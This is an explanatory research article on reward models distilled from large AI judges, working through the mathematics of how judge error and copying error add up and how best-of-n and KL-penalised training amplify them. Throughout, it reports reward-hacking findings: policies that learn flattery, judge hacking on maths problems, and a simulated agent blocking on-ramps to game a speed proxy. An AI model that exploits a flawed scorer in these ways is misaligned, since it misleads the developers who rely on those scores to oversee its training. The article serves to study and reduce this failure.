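# Compounding errors when reward models are distilled from larger AI judges

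## How an AI judge's verdicts become a cheap reward model

A reward model is a program that assigns a numerical score to an AI system's output. Developers use these scores to train language models on tasks that can't be checked mechanically, such as writing a good summary. In the older version of the method, the scores are based on comparisons of outputs made by people. In a newer version, a large language model makes the comparisons. Running a large model on every output in a training run is expensive, so developers often have it label a limited batch, train a smaller model to reproduce those labels, and then use the smaller model for scoring. Training a small model on a larger model's outputs is called distillation.

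A large model, the AI judge (or judge), scores or compares outputs. A smaller model, the student reward model (or student), learns to reproduce the judge's verdicts. Developers then train a third model, the policy, to score well with the student. The student only approximates the judge, which itself only approximates what people want. Training the policy is effectively a search for outputs that the student rates highly, so it has a good chance of finding any kind of output that the student overrates.

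### One chain from start to finish

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method (RLHF) into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against that reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same steps but replaces the human raters with an AI judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, carried out all of these steps for a model that summarizes Reddit posts.

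People start by writing down what they want. Lee and colleagues' instructions define a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human raters do. The judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, received these instructions with a Reddit post and two candidate summaries, and first generated an explanation of why one was better. The researchers then fed this explanation back in and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text. Each label is therefore a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, which carries more information than a single choice. Because the order of the candidates affects a language model's answer, the researchers ran every pair twice with the summaries swapped and averaged the results.

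The student, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, was a much smaller model from the same family as the judge, and it learned to predict these labels. Another copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts, became the policy. It wrote summaries, the student scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring summaries more likely. The judge played no part in this last stage. Human raters liked the resulting summaries about as much as those from a policy trained on human labels, so the method can work. But all the information the policy received about people's preferences had passed through the judge and then the student.

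The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, showed a language model a conversation with two possible replies and one principle drawn at random, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. They trained one reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant. Their four stated motives included needing less human supervision and being able to change the objective without collecting new labels, but not saving compute.

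### What the student learns to copy

Most students output a single number per summary and learn from pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who worked on the same Reddit task with human raters, made theirs by taking a summarization model and adding a final layer that outputs one number. The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that summary y₁ beats summary y₂ for a post x to be

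σ(S(x, y₁) − S(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and S is the student's score. If the label names y₁ as the winner, the loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(S(x, y₁) − S(x, y₂))

A student that scores the winner 2 points above the loser has a loss of about 0.13. If it scores the loser 2 points higher instead, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total loss. For a soft label, in which the judge gives y₁ a probability q of being the better response, the loss is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d), where d is the difference in scores. At q = 0.6, the loss is lowest when d is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes a typical recent case, in which a student with three billion parameters learned from GPT-4's labels by the Bradley-Terry rule.

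The student is sometimes trained on altered versions of the judge's verdicts. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, but a judge that reasons before answering tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. They restricted those probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent before training on them, because otherwise the finished assistant tended to give more extreme responses.

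When the judge gives scores instead of choosing between responses, the natural training method is regression with the loss (S(x, y) − J(x, y))², the squared difference between the student's score and the judge's. Whether a reward model is trained on scores or comparisons may matter little, at least with human feedback. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that a reward model fitted to ratings by least squares was about as accurate as ones fitted to comparisons.

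A student can also copy the judge's written judgments. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judgment as reasoning followed by a verdict, and contrasts models that write one with models that compress the evaluation into a number. The basic training step is the same as for any language model. For each word piece (token) of the judge's text, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the student gave to that token, given everything before it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of student, trained from one judge, gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Some students learned to predict only the score. Others learned the reasoning and the score, then went through a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded them for landing close to the judge's score. The extra round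 mostly helped students produce well-formed judgments, since 5 to 10 percent had been malformed before it, for instance because they never stopped.

Training a student to copy the judge's text creates a problem that training it to copy the judge's numbers does not. In training, the student always continues the judge's reasoning, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead to reasoning unlike any it saw in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the judgment while the teacher supplies its own probability for each token the student chose. (Su and colleagues used it to merge skills rather than to shrink a judge, and their teachers were specialists trained from the same base model as the student.) The student then trains on its own reasoning, but this alone does not train it on the summaries that a policy will later write.

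### Why developers bother with a student

In some training runs, the judge scores the policy's outputs directly. The main reason to train a student instead is the number of outputs to score. Liu and colleagues ended up with about 164,000 examples labelled by their large judge, and this labelling was done only once. Their policy runs lasted up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so a single run could require scoring more than 1.2 million outputs.

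Replacing a large judge with small distilled models can save a lot of compute. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a policy to check factual claims, with a 32-billion-parameter judge supplying most of the reward. One run took 240 GPU-hours. They then trained eight classifiers of about 400 million parameters each on labels from earlier judge calls, and a run using these instead of the judge took 48 GPU-hours. Training the classifiers took about 24 GPU-hours, once, so ten runs would need 504 GPU-hours instead of 2,400. A larger, fairly capable student can also be inexpensive to train. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the cost of distilling an eight-billion-parameter judge at about $340, including $130 in fees for the larger teacher.

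Scoring time depends heavily on how many tokens the scorer has to produce. In timings from *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the same eight-billion-parameter model took 360 seconds to rate a set of answers to school maths problems on a graded scale, and 49 seconds when it only had to produce a single token. A student that writes out its reasoning therefore loses much of the saving from distillation. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each just to host such students, as many machines as they used to train the policy.

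Human labels cost even more than the judge's, which is why a judge is used. Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost six cents per labelled pair at 2023 prices, compared with 67 cents for a human rater.

### Searching for high scores

The simplest way to use the student is best-of-n, which doesn't require retraining the policy. The policy writes n summaries of a post, the student scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a randomized version, which picks each sample with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the sample's score and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, this becomes best-of-n.

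Even best-of-n selection magnifies a mistake. Suppose one summary in a hundred ends by flattering the reader, and the student wrongly rates these summaries above all others. With n = 100, the chance that at least one appears among the samples and wins is 1 − 0.99^100, so flattery rises from 1 percent of sampled summaries to about 63 percent of selected ones.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In GRPO, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues used, the policy writes eight answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average ones less so. PPO, the older algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues used, instead compares each score with a prediction from a separate model. Both algorithms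 repeat this process for hundreds or thousands of steps, each starting from the policy that the last one produced, so the flattering remark can go from 1 percent of summaries to nearly all of them.

To hold the policy back, developers often subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = S(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to summary y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved. A summary that has become 100 times as likely as at the start receives a penalty of about 4.6β. In practice, the student's score arrives at the end of the text, while the penalty builds up token by token (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Stiennon and colleagues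 used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep the summaries close to those that the reward model saw in training.

The penalty only slows the drift. Rewarding the policy for high scores changes what it writes, but the student learned from what earlier models wrote. A mistake about a rare kind of summary adds almost nothing to the student's training loss, because that kind hardly appears among the labelled pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the reward model that best fits the starting model's outputs is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's outputs. More labels on the old outputs do not fix this if no reward model of the chosen kind can match the labels everywhere. Lee and colleagues call a reward model that no longer fits the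 policy's outputs "stale". Bai and colleagues saw the effect early on, when over-trained versions of their assistant began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, as Liu and colleagues did after finding that it did not improve performance.

### Copying error and judge error

A student's fidelity is easily confused with its accuracy. Fidelity is how closely its verdicts match the judge's, whether or not the judge is right. Accuracy is how closely a scorer's verdicts match the truth, or what people want. If the judge overrates long summaries, a student that overrates them too has high fidelity and poor accuracy. Lower fidelity can also mean higher accuracy. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18 percent of cases. A Bradley-Terry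 student cannot reproduce that fault because it scores each summary on its own.

Researchers report fidelity and accuracy with the same few measures:

- Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two scorers reach the same verdict. On pairs, coin-flipping gives about 50 percent; the hired raters of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.
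- Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On a numerical scale it can treat an 8 against a 7 as a much smaller disagreement than an 8 against a 2.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits a student that gives numbers and a reference that says only good or bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good output gets a higher number than a randomly chosen bad one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

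All of these depend on which outputs the tester sampled. A student may agree with its judge on 90 percent of ordinary summaries but on a much smaller share of the summaries a trained policy writes.

A piece of bookkeeping keeps the sources of error apart. Let S be the student's score for an output, J the judge's score, U the score the output deserves, and E_p the average over the outputs of a policy p. Then

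E_p[S − U] = E_p[S − J] + E_p[J − U]

The left side is how much the student overrates the policy's work. E_p[S − J] is copying error, and E_p[J − U] is judge error. The equation holds for any policy and any scores because it only subtracts J and adds it back. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the total difference, true reward minus proxy reward, without splitting it. They describe the target in RLAIF as a compression of "another model's approximation" of human values. Splitting the difference measures the error from the compression (copying error) separately from the error in the approximation (judge error).

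In an invented example on a ten-point scale, the policy's summaries average 6.0 from both the student and the judge before training, while the correct average is 5.8. After training, the student's average is 8.5, the judge's is 7.0, and the correct average is 5.5. The student now overrates the summaries by 3.0 points, half from its error in copying the judge and half from the judge's own error. A developer who checks only the student's scores sees a gain of 2.5 points. The judge's scores show a smaller gain of 1.0, even though the summaries have become slightly worse.

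The subtraction requires all the scores to be on one scale. A Bradley-Terry student's loss depends only on score differences, so adding ten points to the score of every summary of a post doesn't affect training. Someone therefore has to set the zero and the units before comparing S with J. The average copying error can also mislead, because it may be near zero for a student that overrates some summaries and underrates others.

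A developer can measure copying error at any point in training by having the judge score a few hundred of the policy's current outputs and comparing those scores with the reward model's. This doesn't work for judge error, because asking the judge again only returns J. Measuring judge error requires a source outside the chain, such as human raters or an answer key. Many experiments avoid the problem by treating one scorer, called a gold judge, as the truth. This makes U equal to J by definition, so only copying error is left to study.

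*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) isolates judge error instead. The experimenters trained small policies on school maths problems using rewards directly from a judge, which saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. There was no student model, so there was no copying error. The judge accepted more and more solutions as training went on, while the policies' accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. The experimenters could see this because maths problems, unlike Reddit summaries, have known answers.

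## What the mathematics says about errors in a chain of approximations

On any output, the student's total error is the sum of the copying error and the judge's error. How far the student is from what people want overall also depends on whether the two errors fall on different outputs or on the same ones, where they can reinforce or cancel each other. A policy that searches for high scores also changes which outputs matter.

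### Two imperfect links

The simplest chain gives yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether the first of two summaries is better. Suppose the judge agrees with people at rate a and the student agrees with the judge at rate b. The student agrees with people when both links hold. It also agrees with them when both links fail, because reversing a wrong verdict gives the right one. If the student departs from the judge independently of whether the judge is right, the student agrees with people at the rate

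ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For a = 0.85 and b = 0.90 this is 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78.

If the errors are not independent, the student's rate of agreement with people can vary widely. The judge is wrong in 15 percent of cases and the student departs from it in 10 percent. If these cases never overlap, the student is wrong 25 percent of the time and agrees with people at a rate of 0.75. If every departure corrects one of the judge's mistakes, the student is wrong only 5 percent of the time, and the rate is 0.95. In general, if the judge agrees with people at rate a and the student agrees with the judge at rate b, the student's agreement with people lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|, as long as a + b is at least 1. In this example the range spans 20 points, and a developer can find out where the student falls within it only by comparing the student with people directly.

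As a chain gets longer, agreement with its start falls towards chance. With 90 percent agreement at every link and independent errors, it is 82 percent after two links and 66 percent after five. If no two links err on the same case, it is 50 percent after five. These figures assume only two possible verdicts. With many possible verdicts, a second mistake rarely undoes the first, so the figure for independent errors is closer to the product of the links' agreement rates.

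Numerical scores behave similarly. If the judge's scores have correlation r₁ with the true scores and the student's have correlation r₂ with the judge's, the student's correlation with the truth lies between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

These bounds require only that the scores vary and have finite variances. If the student's correlation with the judge and the judge's correlation with the truth are both 0.9, the student's correlation with the truth can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, which is about 26 degrees for 0.9, and two such angles can add up to about 52 degrees or cancel out. If both correlations are 0.7, the lower limit is −0.02, so a student can track its judge fairly well, and the judge can track the truth fairly well, while the student has no useful relation to the truth. The middle value, r₁r₂, applies when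 the student's copying errors are uncorrelated with both the judge's scores and the true ones. The experiments on longer chains address whether real models' errors overlap.

### Picking the highest score

So far the outputs have not been selected by score. Now suppose that the true scores U of a policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge adds an independent normal error of variance 0.25, and the student adds another of the same size, so the student's scores have variance 1.5. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the student gives the best-of-1,000 winner an average score of about 3.24 × √1.5 = 3.97.

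Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. If Z is the student's total error, S − U, then

E[U | S = s] = E[U] + (s − E[U] − E[Z]) × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(Z))

The formula applies only when U and Z are independent and U is normal. It is exact if Z is also normal, and approximately right if Z stays within a narrow range. It is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Here the fraction is 1/1.5, so the winner's true score averages 2.65 and, by the same reasoning, its score from the judge averages 3.31. Each link adds 0.66 points of overrating.

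The loss in output quality is smaller than the error in the student's score. Choosing by true score would give an output with an average true score of 3.24, compared with 2.90 when choosing by the judge's score and 2.65 when choosing by the student's. Using the student instead of the judge therefore lowers quality by a quarter of a point, while the student's score for the winner is 1.3 points too high. Choosing from more candidates still helps, since the best of 10 would have an average true score of only 1.26. The variances of independent errors add, so it takes four equal errors to double the spread of a single one.

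In experiments with trained reward models, Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall as the student's score rose. This couldn't happen if all the assumptions above held, so at least one must fail in practice. They mainly blame outputs unlike the training data, where patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but extra length might stop helping beyond a certain point.

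### Rare mistakes

Best-of-n can return an output only if it is among the n samples. An output with probability p appears there with probability at most np, so selection can make it at most n times as common. The average size of the copying error among selected outputs is therefore at most n times its average before selection. This holds for any scorer and any pattern of errors, provided all the samples come from the same policy.

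A single flaw can come close to that limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the exact probability that best-of-n picks a particular output from a finite set with distinct scores. This probability is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a random output scores no higher than this one, and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If the top-rated output has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, like the flattering summaries in the earlier example, best-of-n picks it from 1,000 samples 63 percent of the time.

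Suppose a student matches its judge exactly except that it overrates that one output by 5 points. On ordinary samples its average error is 0.005 points, and it can disagree with the judge only on pairs that include that output, about 1 pair in 500. Among the selected outputs, the average error is 3.2 points.

Wahi also works through a case in which the true score rises and then falls. There are five possible outputs, with true scores from 0 to 0.9. The scorer is nearly right about the three common ones but gives its highest marks to two rare, poor ones, which occur 3.5 and 0.5 percent of the time. On ordinary samples, its scores correlate with the true scores at 0.93. The average true score rises from 0.31 without selection to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.29 by n = 100. Over the same range, the scorer's own average rises from 0.30 to 0.95. If the scorer instead overrates the most common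 output, and that output is worthless, the true score falls from the start.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The flaw above had a fixed size, but in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors that have no effective limit and for which very large values are not especially rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some other policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as you like. If the true scores are light-tailed, that policy's average true score may be no better than the starting policy's.

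The construction gives a tiny probability to outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³ (for x above 1), and a new policy scores above 10,000 once in every 1,000 attempts. Those outputs add at least 10 points to the new policy's average score, but the KL divergence is only roughly 0.001 × log(0.001 × 10¹²), or about 0.02. If the reference policy's chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10. The KL penalty therefore offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

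This result holds even if the error depends on true quality. It applies to language models because each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. It does not show that training will find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues consider other outcomes more likely under an ordinary penalty. Bounding the reward removes the problem. Distillation can introduce it, because a judge that scores from 0 to 9 can't make an unlimited error, while a Bradley-Terry student's output is unbounded. If the two errors are independent, the chain's total error is heavy-tailed when either of them is.

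In tests, the reward models looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues had Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model from an RLAIF project, score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They could not search every possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

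The theory is more encouraging when errors are light-tailed. If they are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero sends the true score to infinity. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is standard normal, outputs with quality between −1 and 1 receive normal noise of variance 4, and the scorer rates all others exactly. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, yet a very high score almost always belongs to a middling output with a large positive error. They put the limiting true quality of the selected outputs at 0. Working through the example gives 1, the top of the noisy band. Either limit is finite, whereas with independent noise true quality would grow without limit. They suspect that some dependence between error and true quality explains why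 Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall, although they allow for other explanations.

Wahi shows that if errors stay within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M√(KL/2), so a KL limit gives some assurance. Once the KL divergence passes 2, this bound is no longer useful, because it exceeds M and the average error can never change by more than M. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which passes 2 at about n = 20.

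Distance from the starting policy is a poor measure of danger. In another of Wahi's examples, three equally likely outputs are all worthless, but the scorer gives the second one a point. Raising the first output's probability to 0.7 and splitting the rest equally produces a KL divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability to 0.4 produces a KL divergence of 0.013 but raises the average error to 0.4.

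### Why a low training loss is not enough

A developer usually knows how well the student fits its training data, but for a Bradley-Terry student, a good fit may not limit the copying error. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider responses that fall into two groups, such as refusals and helpful answers, where every labelled comparison is between members of the same group. Adding 100 points to the score of every refusal leaves the score difference in each training comparison the same, so the loss doesn't change. Training a policy on these scores would overwhelmingly reward refusals. The same problem can arise if a judge compares answers that use a search tool only with one another.

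A student with small errors on average can still mislead. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a scorer with mean squared error ε² on the starting policy's outputs. They measure regret, the amount by which the selected output's expected true reward falls short of that of some better policy. For true and estimated rewards between 0 and R, they prove that best-of-n has regret of at most a constant times

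R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

C is large if the starting policy rarely produces the better policy's outputs. The bound applies once n is large enough relative to C. As n grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output, but the second term rises because the sample is also more likely to include an overrated one.

The second term follows from the earlier limit on how much more common best-of-n can make an output. Let p be the starting distribution, q the distribution after selection, and e the error. Then

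E_q|e| = E_p[(q/p)|e|] ≤ √(E_p[(q/p)²]) × √(E_p[e²]) ≤ √n × ε

since q/p is never more than n and averages 1 under p. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret really is this large, apart from logarithmic factors, even though the starting policy covers the good outputs well. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 would be an excellent result for a student. The second term is 0.1 at n = 100, and at n = 10,000 it is 1, the full width of the scale.

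These are worst cases. In the Gaussian example ε is 0.71, so the average-error limit at n = 1,000 is about 22 points, while the actual overrating was 1.3. The theorem shows that low average error doesn't guarantee low regret, but it doesn't predict how a typical student will perform.

Correlations lead to a similar conclusion. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that a proxy has correlation r above zero with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs, and that the new policy produces nothing the starting policy never would. With both gains measured in standard deviations, they prove that

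true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which equals the average of q/p over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. The part of the proxy that is unrelated to the truth has size √(1 − r²), and reweighting the outputs can raise its average by at most √χ² · √(1 − r²). For best-of-n with no tied scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

From this we can work out how much search a given correlation safely supports. If the student's scores are normal, a single link with a correlation of 0.9 guarantees some improvement in the true score up to about n = 55. Two such links with unrelated errors have an overall correlation of 0.81, which lowers the limit to about n = 23. The lowest overall correlation two such links can have is 0.62, which lowers it to n = 8. A guarantee up to n = 1,000 would require a correlation of 0.99 between the student's scores and the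 true scores. Beyond these limits the true score may keep rising, as it does in the Gaussian example, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

The correlation also has to be measured on the starting policy's outputs, and it can fail to hold for the new policy's outputs. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. A policy trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

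### How the KL penalty turns sums into products

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no fixed n. The strength of the search depends on the penalty's weight, β, and the policy that maximizes the penalized reward exactly has a known form. It gives each output its starting probability times e^(S/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Writing S as the true score plus the two errors gives

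π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(U/β) × e^((J−U)/β) × e^((S−J)/β)

The first two factors describe the policy that a perfect scorer would have produced. Judge error and copying error each multiply an output's probability by a further factor. At β = 0.1, an output that the judge overrates by 0.3 points becomes about 20 times as likely relative to correctly scored outputs. If the student overrates it by another 0.3 points, it becomes about 400 times as likely. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and overrating every output by the same amount has no effect because the rescaling removes it.

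Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact loss of true reward. With π_U for the policy trained on true scores and π_S for the one trained on the student's, it is

E_{π_U}[U] − E_{π_S}[U] = Cov(U, w × (1 − e^((S−U)/β) / E_{π_U}[e^((S−U)/β)]))

where the covariance is over the starting model's outputs and w is e^(U/β) divided by its average over them. The loss depends on the exponential of the student's total error divided by β, so halving β squares each error's factor. How much reward this costs depends on which outputs the errors favour.

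For bounded rewards, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the student's root-mean-square error, but the constant can be very large. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, one of their expressions for the constant comes to nearly five billion. With a constant that large, the bound is useful only if the student's error is extremely small.

All of this assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which it may not. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained models to summarize posts and to answer safely, PPO and GRPO gained much less reward at each KL divergence than the theoretical maximum, while best-of-n came close to it. The formula therefore describes how much a perfect optimizer would exploit a student's errors, and an actual training run may exploit them less.

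### When a second link helps

The upper ends of the ranges above matter in practice because a student can be more accurate than its judge if the judge's errors are partly random. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 85 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unpredictable from the summaries. A student trained on enough of these labels can't learn the mistakes, so the best it can do is learn the right verdict. It would then agree with its judge only 85 percent of the time and with people every time, which matches the upper limit of 1 − |a − b| when a and b are both 0.85.

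With numerical scores, a student trained by squared error learns to predict the judge's average score among outputs it can't tell apart, and averaging removes independent noise. In the Gaussian example, suppose 0.20 of the judge's error variance of 0.25 is random and 0.05 is systematic. A student that removes the random part and adds 0.10 of its own has a total error variance of 0.15. Best-of-1,000 selection then yields a true score of about 3.02, against 2.90 with the judge. Using the student improves the result whenever it adds less error than it removes, provided the errors remain independent and normal.

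Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a precise version of the averaging argument for groups of reward models. They assume that the models are bounded and drawn independently from a distribution whose average is exactly right for every output. If a developer trains a policy on the mean of k such models, the expected loss of true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so using sixteen models would lead to about a quarter of the loss from using one. The theorem concerns noise that differs between models rather than noise in one model's labels, but the same principle applies.

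Averaging labels does not remove systematic errors, such as a judge's preference for long summaries, because they affect every label. The theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues does not cover such biases.

### Whether the errors compound

"Compounding" suggests compound interest, where each step multiplies what came before. The number of links on its own doesn't usually have that effect. If ε₁ is the root-mean-square judge error and ε₂ the root-mean-square copying error, the student's total is at most ε₁ + ε₂, and it is √(ε₁² + ε₂²) if the errors are uncorrelated and average zero. Best-of-n then multiplies the limit on the total by √n:

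average error among selected outputs ≤ √n × (ε₁ + ε₂)

Each link in the chain adds error, and search multiplies the accumulated error. The table extends the Gaussian example to longer chains, with an independent error of variance 0.25 at every link. Each cell gives the winner's average score from the last model in the chain, followed by the winner's average true score.

| Links | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
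|---|---|---|
| 1 (judge alone) | 1.72 / 1.38 | 3.62 / 2.90 |
| 2 (judge and student) | 1.88 / 1.26 | 3.97 / 2.65 |
| 4 | 2.18 / 1.09 | 4.58 / 2.29 |
| 10 | 2.88 / 0.82 | 6.06 / 1.73 |

Even with ten links in the chain, searching harder improves the true score, though the last model's score becomes a less and less reliable guide to it. "Compounding" is a much better description under a KL penalty, where errors on the same output multiply its probability. This multiplication comes from the optimizer, and without any optimization the same errors would only add.

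The kind of error can matter more than the number of links or the amount of search. Suppose a chain has a single link that is perfect except for one output in 1,000, which it ranks first although its true score is −3. Best-of-1,000 picks such an output 63 percent of the time, and the average true score is about −0.7. The ten-link chain in the table, with noise at every step, still reaches 1.73.

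## How well students match judges on ordinary inputs

These calculations assume a known copying error, which in practice has to be measured. The usual test is to hold out some of the judge's labels, train the student on the rest, and count how often the student agrees with the judge on the held-out outputs. No policy has yet searched for outputs that the student overrates, so these are the easiest conditions the student will face.

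### Perfect copies that training does not find

Image classifiers are a good place to start because the student can have the same architecture as the teacher, the model it copies. A perfect copy is therefore possible, since the student could have the teacher's exact parameters. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how close students come to that in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*

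On an easy task, the student matched its teacher almost perfectly. The researchers trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, to about 85 percent accuracy, and then trained a second network of the same design on the first one's predictions for hundreds of thousands of images. The student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99 percent of test images, so it had copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes too. Agreement was lower on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. There, a deeper network agreed with a teacher of the same design less than 80 percent of the time, even with 50,000 extra synthetic training images. A student trained to copy an ensemble of five such networks agreed with the ensemble 86 percent of the time at best.

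Even these figures overstate how well the students imitate their teachers, because two good classifiers often agree by both being right. A classifier that is 95 percent accurate must agree with an unrelated one that is 75 percent accurate on at least 70 percent of images. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained control students on the predictions of a different teacher. These controls often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

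The main obstacle to copying the teacher was the training process, which often left the student disagreeing with the teacher even on the images it had trained on. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, the student agreed with the teacher on 79 percent of the training images after 300 passes through the data and only 83 percent after 5,000. A lack of capacity can't explain why a network fails to copy an identical one, and larger students were hardly better at copying an ensemble. Other architectures, a larger image collection and a text task (judging whether film reviews were positive) gave similar results. Extra or fresh training images helped only slightly.

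The researchers then started the student at a mixture of random parameters and the teacher's final ones. When the teacher's share was a quarter or less, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5 percent, the student's agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100 percent. A good solution therefore existed, but training from a random start didn't reach it.

More varied training data reveals more of the teacher's behaviour but is harder for the student to fit. A student trained on heavily altered images agreed with an identical teacher on only 60 percent of its training data, yet it matched the teacher better on test images than students trained with some milder alterations did.

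A student reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But a shared starting point may not be enough to raise agreement, which was 77 percent whether or not the student started from the teacher's *initial* parameters.

### What later studies add

Stanton and colleagues found that higher fidelity did not always make students more accurate. When the teacher was a single network, students trained on few images were more accurate than the teacher but lost that advantage as their fidelity rose. Accuracy rose with fidelity when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks.

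The amount of training data may explain part of this. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of identical students trained on the same images, one on the teacher's predictions and the other on the true labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the student that copied the teacher reached about 61 percent accuracy, against 35 percent for the other. With all the data, the gap was only two points. Across dataset sizes, the students that gained most in accuracy also gained most in agreement with the teacher, although none matched it perfectly. Student reward models are probably closer to the low-data case, since they learn from a limited number of labels from a much more capable model. If so, fidelity should matter more for them than Stanton and colleagues' results suggest.

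Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that much of the benefit disappeared when the student was trained on only the teacher's top answer instead of its probabilities. They cite 2023 work by Nagarajan and colleagues, which also found that students deviated from their teachers more than expected.

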